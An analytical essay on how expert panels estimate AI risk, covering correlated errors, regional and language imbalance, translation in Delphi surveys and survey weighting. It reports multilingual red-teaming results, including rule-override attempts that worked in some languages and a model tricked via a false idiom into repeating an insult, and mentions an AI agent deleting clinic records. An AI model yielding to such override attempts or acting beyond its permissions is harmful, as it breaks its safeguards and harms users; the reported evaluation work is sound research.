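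Multiplying 62% by 25% gives a rough chance of 15% by 2031. The 272-expert panel put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities alone at 21.5% by September 2030, although its threshold for deaths was over a million. Some of the gap must come from definitions, since the 272 experts could count losses that build up gradually and harms such as the collapse of democracy. But the two panels also seem to see the risk differently, and events up to 2031 will provide some evidence about which is closer.

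LEAP also asked experts about a larger disaster, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Scoring these forecasts is unlikely to teach anyone much, but because they are split by scenario, readers can correct one part of the judgement, the probability of each scenario. If we ignore the moderate scenario, someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance should put the overall risk at 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%. If AI then advances so fast that they raise the 20% to 70%, they can update the risk to 3.8% without asking the experts again.

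Conditional forecasts are harder to score. Experts expected Americans to report $25 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 if AI progress is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's figure will be available long before we know which forecast to compare it with, because the scenarios describe AI progress up to 2030.

Even when the outcome is clear, a question's wording can determine whether a forecast is scored as correct. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models. An expert who had predicted early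 government action would get no credit, although they had understood the politics well.

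## What goes wrong when one region or discipline dominates the panel?

Members of a panel drawn mostly from one region or discipline may share an error, which averaging their judgments can't remove. They may also share a gap in their knowledge, so nobody names a failure mode that outsiders know well. Inviting more people from the same background barely reduces the error and doesn't fill the gap.

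### Shared error

Averaging helps less the more the experts' errors move together, and a short calculation shows by how much.

Suppose *n* experts estimate the same quantity. Each expert's error has variance σ², which is its average squared size, and the errors of any two experts have correlation *r*. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. To find the variance of the panel's average, we add up a term for every pairing of one error with another and divide by *n*². In *n* of these pairings an expert is paired with themselves, which adds σ² each time. The other *n*(*n* − 1) pair two different people and add *r*σ² each. The result is

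variance of the average = (σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

The average of *m* independent experts would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent experts who would be as precise as the actual panel:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

For 272 experts whose errors correlate at 0.3, this is 272/82.3, or about 3.3. Other values show how quickly the benefit of a large panel disappears:

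| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 272 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 272 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 18.7 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

We can think of each expert's error as having a private part and a part that everyone on the panel shares. Averaging removes only the private part, so if the shared part accounts for a proportion *r* of the variance, the effective sample size can't exceed 1/*r*. If *r*, which is also the correlation between two experts' errors, is 0.3, even an infinitely large panel's error would typically be √0.3, or about 55%, of a single expert's.

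The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration. Nobody knows the real figure for AI risk panels, because calculating it requires the true answers. Agreement among experts isn't enough to estimate it either, since they may agree because they are all correct. But past forecasting errors suggest that it is well above zero. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, and more people from either group would probably have repeated the mistake.

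Shared error also makes published margins of error too narrow. Saeri and colleagues gave a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for their 21.5% estimate on dangerous capabilities. That interval reflects only differences among the 120 people who rated the risk. Allowing for shared error as well would multiply its width by √([1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/(1 − *r*)), where *n* is the number of raters and *r* is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0.3 would make the interval about seven times as wide, enough to cover most of the plausible range, and a correlation of only 0.05 would make it 2.7 times as wide.

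People from other regions help a panel if they make different errors. If errors correlate at 0.3 within a region and 0.1 between regions, a panel of 100 people from one region has an effective sample size of 3.3. This rises to 3.7 if ten of the 100 come from a second region, and to 4.8 if 50 do. These gains are modest, and they disappear if errors correlate as strongly between regions as within them.

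### Counting the regions on a panel

A simpler measure describes how concentrated a panel is. Square each region's share of the panel, add the squares, and divide 1 by the total. If eight regions had equal shares, the answer would be eight. For the 211 members of the 272-expert panel whose region is known, it is 3.05, so the panel is about as concentrated as one with three regions of equal size. (This resembles the 3.3 above only by coincidence. One number describes where people live, the other how their errors move together.)

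The answer depends on how the regions are divided. In *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) surveyed 54 experts, of whom 91% worked in Europe or North America. They counted the European Union and the rest of Europe separately, which also gives 3.05. Counting Europe as one region gives 2.3.

Losing a small group also barely changes the measure. Removing the two African members from the 272-expert panel lowers it only from 3.05 to 2.99, even though those two people could matter more for naming failure modes than any fifty others.

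### Failure modes that nobody names

Suppose an AI system fails in a way that 30% of African experts, and nobody else, would mention if asked. A panel with two African experts has a 1 − 0.7² = 51% chance of hearing about it. With five the chance is 83%, and with twenty it is 99.9%. Adding a thousand Europeans to the panel with two African experts would leave the chance at 51%.

Loth and colleagues offered Africa and Latin America as answers to the question about location, but no respondent on their disinformation panel chose either. The panel rated deepfake video the most threatening form of AI-generated content in politics. In health, it rated text the most threatening and audio the least. Experts from a country where medical rumours spread mainly through voice messages might have disagreed, but we can't tell from the answers of people who work elsewhere.

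A panel that lacks a discipline, like one that lacks a region, can miss relevant ideas. Loth and colleagues asked about five ways to fight disinformation and later regretted omitting a sixth, psychological inoculation, which exposes people to weakened forms of manipulation so they learn to resist it. They cite evidence that its effects last. None of the 54 experts brought it up. About 39% were AI researchers or developers, and the seven categories for respondents' work did not include psychology, though a few psychologists may have been counted under other categories.

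Having someone from a region on the panel doesn't guarantee that they rate every risk on a fixed list. On average, 35% of the 272 experts rated each risk. If the two African members chose risks independently at that rate, there is a 42% chance that neither of them rated a particular risk, and we would expect about ten of the 24 risks to have no rating from either.

Averaging can also hide a failure mode that does get onto the list. Suppose two of 211 panellists put the chance that it will cause a serious disaster somewhere in the world at 60%, because they have watched it develop in their own country, and the other 209 put it at 2%. The mean is 2.5% and the median is 2%. If twenty of the 211 put it at 60%, the mean rises only to 7.5% and the median is still 2%.

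This would be a bad mistake if the minority were right. The worldwide probability of a disaster can't be lower than the probability for one country, because a disaster there is included in the worldwide figure. The two might be wrong, and organisers shouldn't believe every outlier. But organisers can check whether the other 209 have looked at evidence from that country or are giving a low number to something they have never heard of.

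### Do disciplines see AI differently?

These dangers depend on whether groups differ. For forecasts of AI progress, disciplines seem to matter little. Murphy and colleagues compared LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers in pairs on 68 forecasts, which makes 408 comparisons. Of these, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is hard to interpret because many comparisons overlap, with the same people answering the same question for several different years.

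LEAP's experts disagree with one another, but not along professional lines. Differences between individuals account for about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and their uncertainty about their own answers accounts for the rest. The professional groups are fairly small, with 68 to 119 people each, so moderate differences between them could have gone unnoticed. Everyone in these groups also follows AI closely, and an economist who studies AI may have more in common with a computer scientist than with other economists.

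Forecasting background makes a somewhat larger difference. LEAP's superforecasters expected significantly less progress than the experts in 26% of forecasts and more in 4%. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, compared with 8% for the median superforecaster. But superforecasters expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in 45% of sales from newly approved drugs by 2040, while experts expected 25%.

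The gap is much wider for extreme risks. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI specialists put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. This difference doesn't show which group is right, but it means an organiser could change the headline result severalfold by changing the mix of people invited.

Researchers within AI also differ about danger. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, who rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

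| Statement | Safety researchers | Other academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AI better at science than the best humans | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

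On the first statement, a panel with 80% safety researchers and 20% other academics would average 1.9, or disagreement. Reversing the proportions gives 2.9, almost neutral. All three groups agreed with the last statement, so the effect of the panel's makeup also depends on the question.

Safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme. Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered these questions. Even with so few respondents, the gaps are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance, but they may reflect the views of one fellowship more than those of safety researchers in general.

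Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about safety research. About 63% of all respondents knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. Field suggests that explaining such concepts would help. It might, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, so low concern may cause the lack of knowledge rather than result from it.

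These surveys suggest that disciplines differ more about how dangerous AI is than about how fast it will improve. A failure-mode panel assesses danger, so LEAP's small differences offer its organisers little reassurance.

Some organisers choose one discipline deliberately. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) asked 53 researchers which technical work would do most to prevent severe harm from AI. It recruited mainly people who had written the papers that illustrated its 105 research areas, and left out governance and the study of how people use AI. That scope is reasonable for dividing up a technical research budget, but the results can't show whether a government would prevent more harm by spending $10 million on AI laboratories or on training hospital staff.

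The respondents also rated the areas they knew best. All but one found at least one area both important and likely to benefit from more money, as we would expect from people rating fields they had chosen to work in. Three people gave the top-ranked area, the study of how abilities emerge as AI models grow, its perfect score for importance. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as a rough indication of direction.

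### Do regions see AI differently?

There is less evidence on regions. The clearest difference appears in a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018). Researchers who did their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task in about 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who did theirs in North America. The two groups differed even though they worked in the same field and had published at the same leading conferences.

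That survey is now old, and its questions were about dates, not harms. It also put Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and Oceania into a single "other" group because so few respondents came from those places. Even a survey of hundreds of specialists can therefore have too few respondents from most of the world's countries to support any conclusions about them.

News coverage gives indirect evidence about harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to sort 12,385 articles about AI's negative effects, published from 2022 to 2024 in six countries. These are the percentages of each country's articles that covered three of the seven types of risk:

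| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Misuse by malicious people | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

Social, economic and environmental harm came first in South Africa and the United States, and misuse came first in the other four countries. If experts learn about AI failures partly from their national news, Australian and South African panels would start with different examples in mind.

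News coverage is a poor measure of harm. Indian outlets wrote least about discrimination, even though Vedula and colleagues found severe caste bias in language models. The news sample included only free English-language articles, so it left out most of what Indians read.

Political differences within one country can be as large as differences between countries. In the United States, 36.1% of articles in right-leaning outlets covered discrimination and toxic content, compared with 24.9% in left-leaning outlets. That gap is slightly wider than the one between Israel and India, the two countries furthest apart on this risk. The outlets also meant different things by discrimination, with right-leaning outlets reporting chatbots biased against conservatives and left-leaning outlets reporting algorithms that refused mortgages to people of colour. Two panellists who gave "discrimination" the same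 high rating could therefore have different failures in mind, and a panel balanced by region could still lean heavily to one political side.

The larger study by Allaham and colleagues, which covers 27 countries in six regions, points to more agreement. Societal risks ranked first in every region, with shares ranging from 43.0% of articles in the Middle East to 55.6% in Africa, and legal and rights-related risks ranked second. The order of the other risks varied by region. Content safety, which includes child abuse material and violent content, appeared in 15.6% of Middle Eastern articles but only 6.2% of Asian ones. Threats to humanity's existence appeared in 9.0% of European articles and got the least attention in Africa.

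The apparent agreement is partly due to broad categories. "Societal risks" covers both fake election news and lost jobs, so the top concern can be the same in two regions even when the failures behind it are quite different. The language model matched human coders less well than in the six-country study, so small differences between regions may be classification errors. The sample also contains no outlets from Latin America.

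### When is an unbalanced panel harmless?

The regional balance of a panel matters only if experts from different regions would give different ratings, so a list of members is not enough reason to dismiss a panel. In a panel with two groups, changing the balance moves the average by the change in one group's share multiplied by the gap between the groups' average estimates. Suppose one region has 79% of the panel and its members give a 20% chance of disaster, while everyone else gives 24%. Moving to equal shares would raise the panel's average by 0.29 × 4, or about 1.2 percentage points. If the estimates were 10% and 40%, the same change would raise it by 8.7 points.

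Reweighting LEAP's answers hardly changed the results, but this is a weak test of whether regional imbalance matters. Murphy and colleagues' weights lowered North America's share only from 67% to 62%, so even a 20-point gap between North Americans and everyone else would have moved the average by one point.

A proper test would compare how people from different regions answered the same questions, and would need many more people than current panels have. The published interval for dangerous capabilities implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points. If panellists from every region were equally likely to rate this risk, about 40 North Americans and seven or eight Asians did so. The two groups' averages would have to differ by about 21 points, as much as the panel's estimate itself, for the difference to be statistically significant. Reliably detecting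 a 10-point difference would take about 110 raters from each region.

Finding no significant difference between regions on this panel would therefore prove very little. Only North America and Europe have enough members for a useful comparison, and even that comparison could easily miss a gap of less than about 12 points.

Similar ratings would also show only that the imbalance does little harm to the ratings. Experts in Nairobi and Boston may agree about all 24 risks on a list while the experts in Nairobi know of a 25th. To test for that, organisers would need to let experts name failure modes freely in the first round, then count those that only one region named. They could measure shared error by sorting forecasts with known outcomes by region and checking whether people from the same place tend to err in the same direction.

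### Lessons from the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has faced criticism over its balance of authors for much longer than any AI panel. In *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, Corbera and colleagues (2016) traced the education, careers and co-authors of the people who wrote the panel's 2014 report on limiting climate change. They found persistent inequality between North and South. American and British institutions had trained a large share of the authors. Economists, engineers and natural scientists were central, and hardly any authors came from the humanities.

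Corbera and colleagues doubted that inviting people from more countries would widen the range of views as much as hoped, because so many authors had similar training and careers. But their study describes the authors and their networks, and doesn't measure how a different group would have changed the report. That is hard to measure because a chapter's subject influences who writes it. If a chapter with many African authors has more on drought in Africa, the organisers may have chosen those authors because the chapter was about Africa. A cleaner test would be to give the same literature to two teams with different backgrounds and compare what they write.

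The same doubt applies to AI panels that count nationalities. A Kenyan and a Canadian who studied under the same professor in London may make the same mistakes about how fast AI will improve, so having both adds little independent judgement. But if the Kenyan now works in Nairobi, they may know how a lending app treats people there, which the Canadian can't easily find out. A single "country" field can't record both where experts trained, which matters more for shared error, and where they work, which matters more for the failures they can name.

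## What is lost when a panel works in one language?

A specialist in Nairobi may have learned about a lending app's faults from borrowers who complained in Swahili. An English-language panel can lose that knowledge when organisers compile the list of risks, when experts decide whether to answer, and when panellists explain their estimates to one another.

### What English-only searches miss

The 24 risks in the 272-expert study come from the MIT AI Risk Repository. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues searched an academic database and seven preprint servers for documents that classify AI risks (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). They excluded non-English documents because they lacked the resources to find and translate them. Their search terms were also in English, so dropping the language limit would have added only papers with an English title, abstract or keywords.

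The team also excluded documents about a single place or industry. A Hindi report on caste bias in Indian hiring software would have been excluded for both its language and its narrow scope, and an English version would still have been excluded for its scope. Both rules make sense for a general list that a small team has to maintain, but they leave gaps that translating the 24 definitions into Hindi would not fill.

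Nobody seems to have measured how much these rules leave out. The best comparison comes from biodiversity research. Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues (2021), in *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity*, screened 419,679 papers in 16 languages other than English and found 1,234 studies that tested whether a conservation measure works. An English-language database built by the same criteria had 4,412, so about 22% of the combined studies were not in English.

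The missing studies also covered different places and animals. On a map divided into squares of two degrees of latitude and longitude, the English studies covered 952 squares, and the others added 238 (25%). They also added 217 bird species (32%), 64 mammals (9%) and nine amphibians (5%). According to *Growth of non-English-language literature on biodiversity conservation*, most information on Japan's endemic and threatened bats is available only in Japanese.

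In ten of the 16 languages, the extra studies were significantly more likely to use less robust designs, such as measuring a site only after the conservation work. Weak designs matter a lot for estimating how well a measure works, but much less for finding out that a problem exists. A poorly designed Portuguese survey of benefit claimants could likewise be enough to put a failure mode on a panel's list, even if nobody should use its percentages.

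AI research may lose less than conservation does, because its technical papers are mostly in English. But evidence of harm, such as complaints, court rulings and local news reports, is usually in the language of the people affected. Even studies of regional differences can miss this evidence. Allaham and colleagues chose English-language articles for their six-country news study partly because the researchers spoke English, and took their search terms from *The New York Times* and the AI Incident Database.

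### Who answers in English, and how much they say

Some specialists ignore an English questionnaire because they can't read it well enough. Others could, but don't have time to read 24 definitions and other people's comments in a second language. Hospital managers and benefits advisers are more likely to drop out than researchers who publish in English. Language can be an obstacle for practitioners even in rich countries. *Languages Are Still a Major Barrier to Global Science* (Amano, González-Varo and Sutherland, 2016) reports that 54% of directors of protected areas in Spain called languages a barrier to using science.

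People who do answer in a second language may say less. Suppose a panellist in Lima knows why an AI agent deleted a clinic's records. In Spanish, they would name the software, the setting that caused the problem and the number of clinics that use it, but in English they write only "agents have too many permissions here". The other panellists find this too vague to change their estimates. This is a serious loss in a Delphi, where most of the benefit comes from the written reasons. Anonymity makes it worse, because nobody can tell that the remark came from someone with first-hand knowledge.

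An exercise in Singapore gives a rough idea of the difference language makes. In November 2024, the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology. They tested four language models for cultural bias, once in English and once in a language of their region. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the experts flagged 829 biased answers in English and 1,380 in the regional languages, or two-thirds more. Part of the increase may be because the models were more biased in those languages, but IMDA also thinks the experts' command of each language influenced the results.

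The easiest remedy is to let panellists comment in whichever language they prefer, even if the questions are only in English. Organisers should also ask for panellists' first languages, because a panel can have members from 37 countries and still consist almost entirely of people who are comfortable in English.

### Translating probability words

Words such as "unlikely" are vague even within one language. Some English speakers take it to mean a 5% chance and others 50%. The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, gives its probability words fixed meanings, such as a chance of at most 10% for "very unlikely". It publishes reports in six languages, so each translated word has to mean the same as the original.

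The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public in 24 countries, using 17 languages, to read sentences from IPCC reports and say what probability they thought the IPCC meant. Their answers were generally closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. This pattern was very stable across the samples, so most of the misunderstanding doesn't come from bad translation into one particular language.

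Other participants saw the same sentences with a numerical range beside each word. Their answers were closer to the IPCC's meanings, distinguished the words more clearly, and agreed more across countries and languages. For the most extreme words, the numbers doubled the share of answers that fitted the IPCC's definitions, according to Fordham Now, a university news site. Extreme words matter most for an AI panel, since a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 25% will badly misjudge the panel's view of how likely a catastrophe is.

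Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to pair probability words with numerical ranges, and to let authors narrow a range when the evidence allows. For example, "likely" might mean 60–85% by default but 65–75% in a particular sentence. An AI panel can go further and ask for numbers from the start. It should also ask panellists to put a number beside any probability word in their comments, because a translator can't know whether "quite possible" meant 10% or 40%.

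Numbers don't solve everything, because research on calibration suggests that people from different countries may use a percentage scale differently. The study also tested how the public reads probabilities, not how experts produce them. Numbers can also be mistranslated. In Spanish, *billón* means a million million, so translating the 272-expert study's $100 billion threshold for catastrophe as "100 billones" would raise it a thousandfold, to roughly the world economy's annual output.

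Two people can give the same percentage for different events. Spanish uses *seguridad* for both "safety" and "security". The repository has one category for security vulnerabilities and a whole group for AI safety failures, and a Spanish-speaking panellist might reasonably take both to be about hackers. If that panellist and an English speaker both answer 20%, they only appear to agree.

### Failures that only speakers notice

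AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom jointly tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). They translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to make a model ignore its rules. Speakers of each language judged whether the models' answers were acceptable.

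On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Most languages scored slightly below English, but all stayed within about 10–15% of it. But on privacy, English scored about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other. The models were weakest at resisting attempts to override their rules. Only about half the answers in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili (Swahili) were acceptable for at least one model. Both models date from 2024 and the results come from single runs, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.

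The speakers' notes are more useful to a panel on failure modes than the averages:

| Language | What speakers noticed |
|---|---|
| Farsi | Asked about a neighbour making unlicensed firearms, a model advised talking to the neighbour. In English, it advised avoiding contact and reporting them. |
| Cantonese | The models rarely answered fully in Cantonese. One replied entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin 42% of the time. |
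| Telugu | An answer to a question about a man in Yokohama became incomprehensible, then switched to English and discussed an American actress. |
| Kiswahili | Some answers repeated the question or answered a different one. |
| Korean | In 127 cases, an attempt to override the rules worked in only one of the two languages. That language was Korean in 98 cases and English in 29. |

Someone who doesn't read Farsi would have no reason to suspect the advice about the neighbour. The team used a third language model as a judge, and it passed that answer. The model's verdict differed from the human judges' in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15.0% of Telugu ones. Often an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, and the model passed it because of the warning. The human judgements were not perfectly reliable either, since four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another and only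 one person assessed the Farsi answers.

Because the team translated existing English prompts, the test mainly shows whether known failures also happen in other languages. It is less suited to finding failures that no English speaker has thought of. The institutes' later test of AI agents went a little further. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 158 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, including ten fraud tasks that Kenya's team wrote for the exercise.

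The Singapore exercise began with local experts' concerns. IMDA gave them nine categories of bias, and the Indian experts added caste. The Vietnamese experts pointed out that age bias in their country can disadvantage young people, because older people receive more respect. A panellist in Hanoi and one in Boston could both rate "age discrimination" as severe, with the first thinking of bias against the young and the second of bias against the old.

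Some of the biased answers were recognisable only to people who knew the language well. A Thai expert falsely told a model that an idiom about an old chicken and a snakehead fish describes stubborn older women, and the model repeated the insult. The idiom is often used for someone clever or experienced, but a reader relying on a translation probably wouldn't have known that and would have taken the answer for a harmless language lesson.

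Graders confirmed bias in 49.2% of the answers that experts flagged in English and 67.2% of those flagged in regional languages. For problems specific to one country, the figures were 44.3% and 77.3%. Because these are shares of flagged answers, they don't measure how often the models were biased. People affiliated with IMDA graded the English answers, while a grader from each country graded those in the regional language, so some of the gap may come from differences in how strictly they graded. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that a second Singapore challenge, with participants from 14 countries, again found inadequate protection in multiple languages, this time against data leaks.

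### How to run a Delphi in several languages

No published AI risk panel seems to have run a full Delphi in several languages. The workshops IMDA ran before the challenge come closest. Experts from each country gave at least ten examples of bias in English and their own language, discussed them, and voted on the categories that mattered most in their country. IMDA then merged the categories into four, plus a fifth for problems unique to one country. The fifth category is worth copying because it kept caste on the list when IMDA shortened it.

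The experts at the workshops talked openly before they voted and had no second round, so the workshops were not a Delphi. IMDA reports that the experts quickly reached consensus, which may mean that the answers were obvious or that nobody wanted to object. A Delphi would collect the examples privately first.

Translation should begin while the organisers can still change the English questions. Two people translate each question separately and settle their differences. A third, who hasn't seen the original, then translates their version back into English. This back-translation catches errors such as the thousandfold mistake with *billón*. It can miss subtler ones, because a skilled translator may guess from context that *seguridad* meant "safety" and write the right English word, even though panellists would misunderstand the Spanish.

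Pilot interviews can catch problems that back-translation misses. In each language, the organisers ask roughly five specialists to explain every question in their own words and give an example. If three of them illustrate "AI safety failures" with a hacking case, the translation needs a definition or a different phrase. The interviews should also cover local law. In the joint tests, Canada's team used a Cantonese translation of a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* and judged the answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. The poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the prompt no longer tested for copyright violation, even though it was translated correctly.

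In the first round, panellists name failure modes in their own language. Someone who speaks that language and knows the subject should help merge the answers, working from the original text. If the organisers translate everything into English first, "caste-based rejection" may become "discrimination" before anyone has decided to merge the two. The merged list then goes back to panellists in their own languages.

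Between rounds, every panellist needs to read everyone else's reasons. The organisers should translate every comment into each of the panel's languages and offer the originals separately on request, with any identifying details removed. Labelling a comment "translated from Telugu" would identify its writer if the panel had only one Telugu speaker. Panellists should also be able to ask, through the organisers, what a comment means, since a puzzling argument may just be badly translated.

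Finally, the organisers need to check that the questions mean the same in each language. They can ask everyone to rate the same short incident. Suppose the average severity is 3.4 among those answering in Korean and 2.6 among those answering in English. The severity labels may sound stronger in one language, or the two groups may really disagree. To find out, the organisers can randomly assign panellists who are fluent in both languages to one version or the other. With ten people per version, and ratings with a standard deviation of one point, a gap would have to reach about 0.9 points to be statistically significant, so a small panel can reveal a badly mistranslated scale but will probably miss subtler differences.

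### Cost, delay and machine translation

Most of the cost comes from translating panellists' comments. Suppose 100 panellists, 20 in each of five languages, write 500 words each in a round. Translating those 50,000 words into the other four languages means 200,000 words of translation. At 2,500 words a day, this takes 80 translator-days, or eight working days for ten translators. A three-round Delphi has two such exchanges, so the panel would take about three weeks longer. That delay is tolerable for a study that already lasts three months, but 160 days of professional translation may cost more than the rest of the project.

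Organisers can simplify the work by translating everything through English. Five languages, including English, then require translation in eight directions instead of 20, and nobody has to find a specialist who translates from Telugu into Korean. But a Telugu comment reaches Korean readers after two translations, either of which could distort its meaning.

Machine translation can remove most of the cost, but its quality varies by language. For the joint tests, Canada's team used Microsoft's translation software and had a native speaker correct the results. The Cantonese needed massive corrections because the software kept mixing in Mandarin. The team also noted that its Farsi prompts were in formal language, which differs substantially from how people may chat with an AI system. Newer translation systems are probably better, but organisers should test them on 50 real comments in each language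 before relying on them.

Machine translation tends to be worst in languages with little digital text, which are also languages where AI systems make mistakes that outsiders don't notice. Automatic summaries of comments, like those in the 272-expert study, carry a similar risk. A summary that drops one badly translated remark about a Telugu chatbot could remove the only report of that failure. People should therefore check the definitions, the scales, every failure mode that only one person named, and the reasons behind unusually high or low estimates, and can leave the rest to machine translation.

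If organisers can't afford to run every round in several languages, they should do so in the first, where a single comment can add a failure mode to the list. Panellists who read English could then do the later ratings, as long as someone translates the final list for the people who named failures in their own language and lets them correct it before the rating starts.

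## Can quotas or weights correct an unbalanced panel?

Organisers whose panel comes mostly from one region or discipline can give more weight to answers from underrepresented experts, or recruit more of them. Weighting is much cheaper because it uses answers already collected. It works reasonably well when a group is somewhat too small, but badly when the group has only two members, and it cannot work when the group has none.

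### How raking works

Pollsters usually weight their samples by raking, which adjusts the weights for one trait at a time until the sample matches chosen targets. Suppose 80 of a panel's 100 experts are from North America or Europe, and 70 are engineers. The organisers want the experts from North America or Europe to carry half the total weight, and the engineers to carry half as well.

They start with region. The 80 experts from North America and Europe should count as 50, so each gets a weight of 50/80 = 0.625. Each of the other 20 gets 50/20 = 2.5. Engineers now hold 62.5% of the weight, so the organisers multiply every engineer's weight by 50/62.5 = 0.8 and everyone else's by 50/37.5 = 1.33. That corrects the disciplines but leaves North America and Europe with 46.7%, so they adjust region again, then discipline, until both are close enough:

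| Group | People | After adjusting region | After adjusting discipline | Final total | Final weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America and Europe, engineers | 60 | 37.5 | 30.0 | 31.7 | 0.53 |
| North America and Europe, others | 20 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 0.92 |
| Elsewhere, engineers | 10 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 18.3 | 1.83 |
| Elsewhere, others | 10 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 31.7 | 3.17 |

Battaglia, Hoaglin and Frankel (2009), in *Practical Considerations in Raking Survey Data*, report that raking usually takes 3 to 10 rounds. The last trait adjusted matches its target exactly, so they advise adjusting the most important trait last.

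As Pew Research Center explains, raking needs only the overall share for each trait. Organisers must know what share of experts should be engineers and what share should come from Asia, but not what share should be Asian engineers. A panel can therefore match every target and still have odd combinations of traits. Suppose all 20 experts from outside North America and Europe were engineers. Meeting both targets would then require giving no weight to the 60 engineers from North America and Europe, and the software would push their weights closer to zero in every round.

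Very small categories also cause problems because they produce very unequal weights. Battaglia and colleagues suggest that researchers consider merging any category with less than about 2% of the sample. On the 272-expert panel, Africa (0.9%) and Latin America (1.4%) fall below that threshold. Merging them would make the weights less unequal, but it would also treat a Nigerian's answer as interchangeable with a Brazilian's. Battaglia and colleagues accept that a small category is sometimes worth keeping.

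Pew Research Center compared several ways of weighting online polls and found that accuracy depended much more on which traits the pollsters used than on the statistical method. Complex methods using machine learning did little better than raking, a simpler method. In two earlier studies that Pew cites, weighting on basic demographics often barely reduced bias and sometimes increased it. A trait is useful if it is related both to people's answers and to whether they took part. For an AI panel, whether someone has investigated an AI incident might therefore be a better trait than age.

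### What raking changed in LEAP

Murphy and colleagues raked LEAP's answers on continent, experience, age, gender, education, employment at a top AI lab and ties to Effective Altruism. For five of these traits, the first survey looked like this:

| Trait | Target | Before weighting | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| Average experience | 14 years | 12 years | 13 years |
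| Men | 77% | 78% | 78% |
| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Ties to Effective Altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |

Murphy and colleagues measured how far the weights moved the forecasts by dividing each change in the median by the standard deviation of the experts' answers. The typical change was zero in all three surveys, but a few results did depend on the weights. The largest changes were a fall of 0.38 standard deviations and a rise of 0.28, which would be about 8 and 6 percentage points if the answers had a standard deviation of 20 points.

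A median can also stay the same despite large changes in the weights if many experts gave that exact answer, such as 20%. LEAP's first surveys were mostly about AI's progress and adoption, and halving the weight of people tied to Effective Altruism could matter more on questions about danger, where Field's survey found large gaps between safety researchers and other academics.

Raking weighted the panel to match LEAP's original invitation list, so it corrected for nonresponse but not for whom the list left out. Even perfect raking would leave Africa, Latin America and Oceania with a combined 3% of the weight. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They call "representative" a contested term and use it only to mean that the weighted panel resembles their list.

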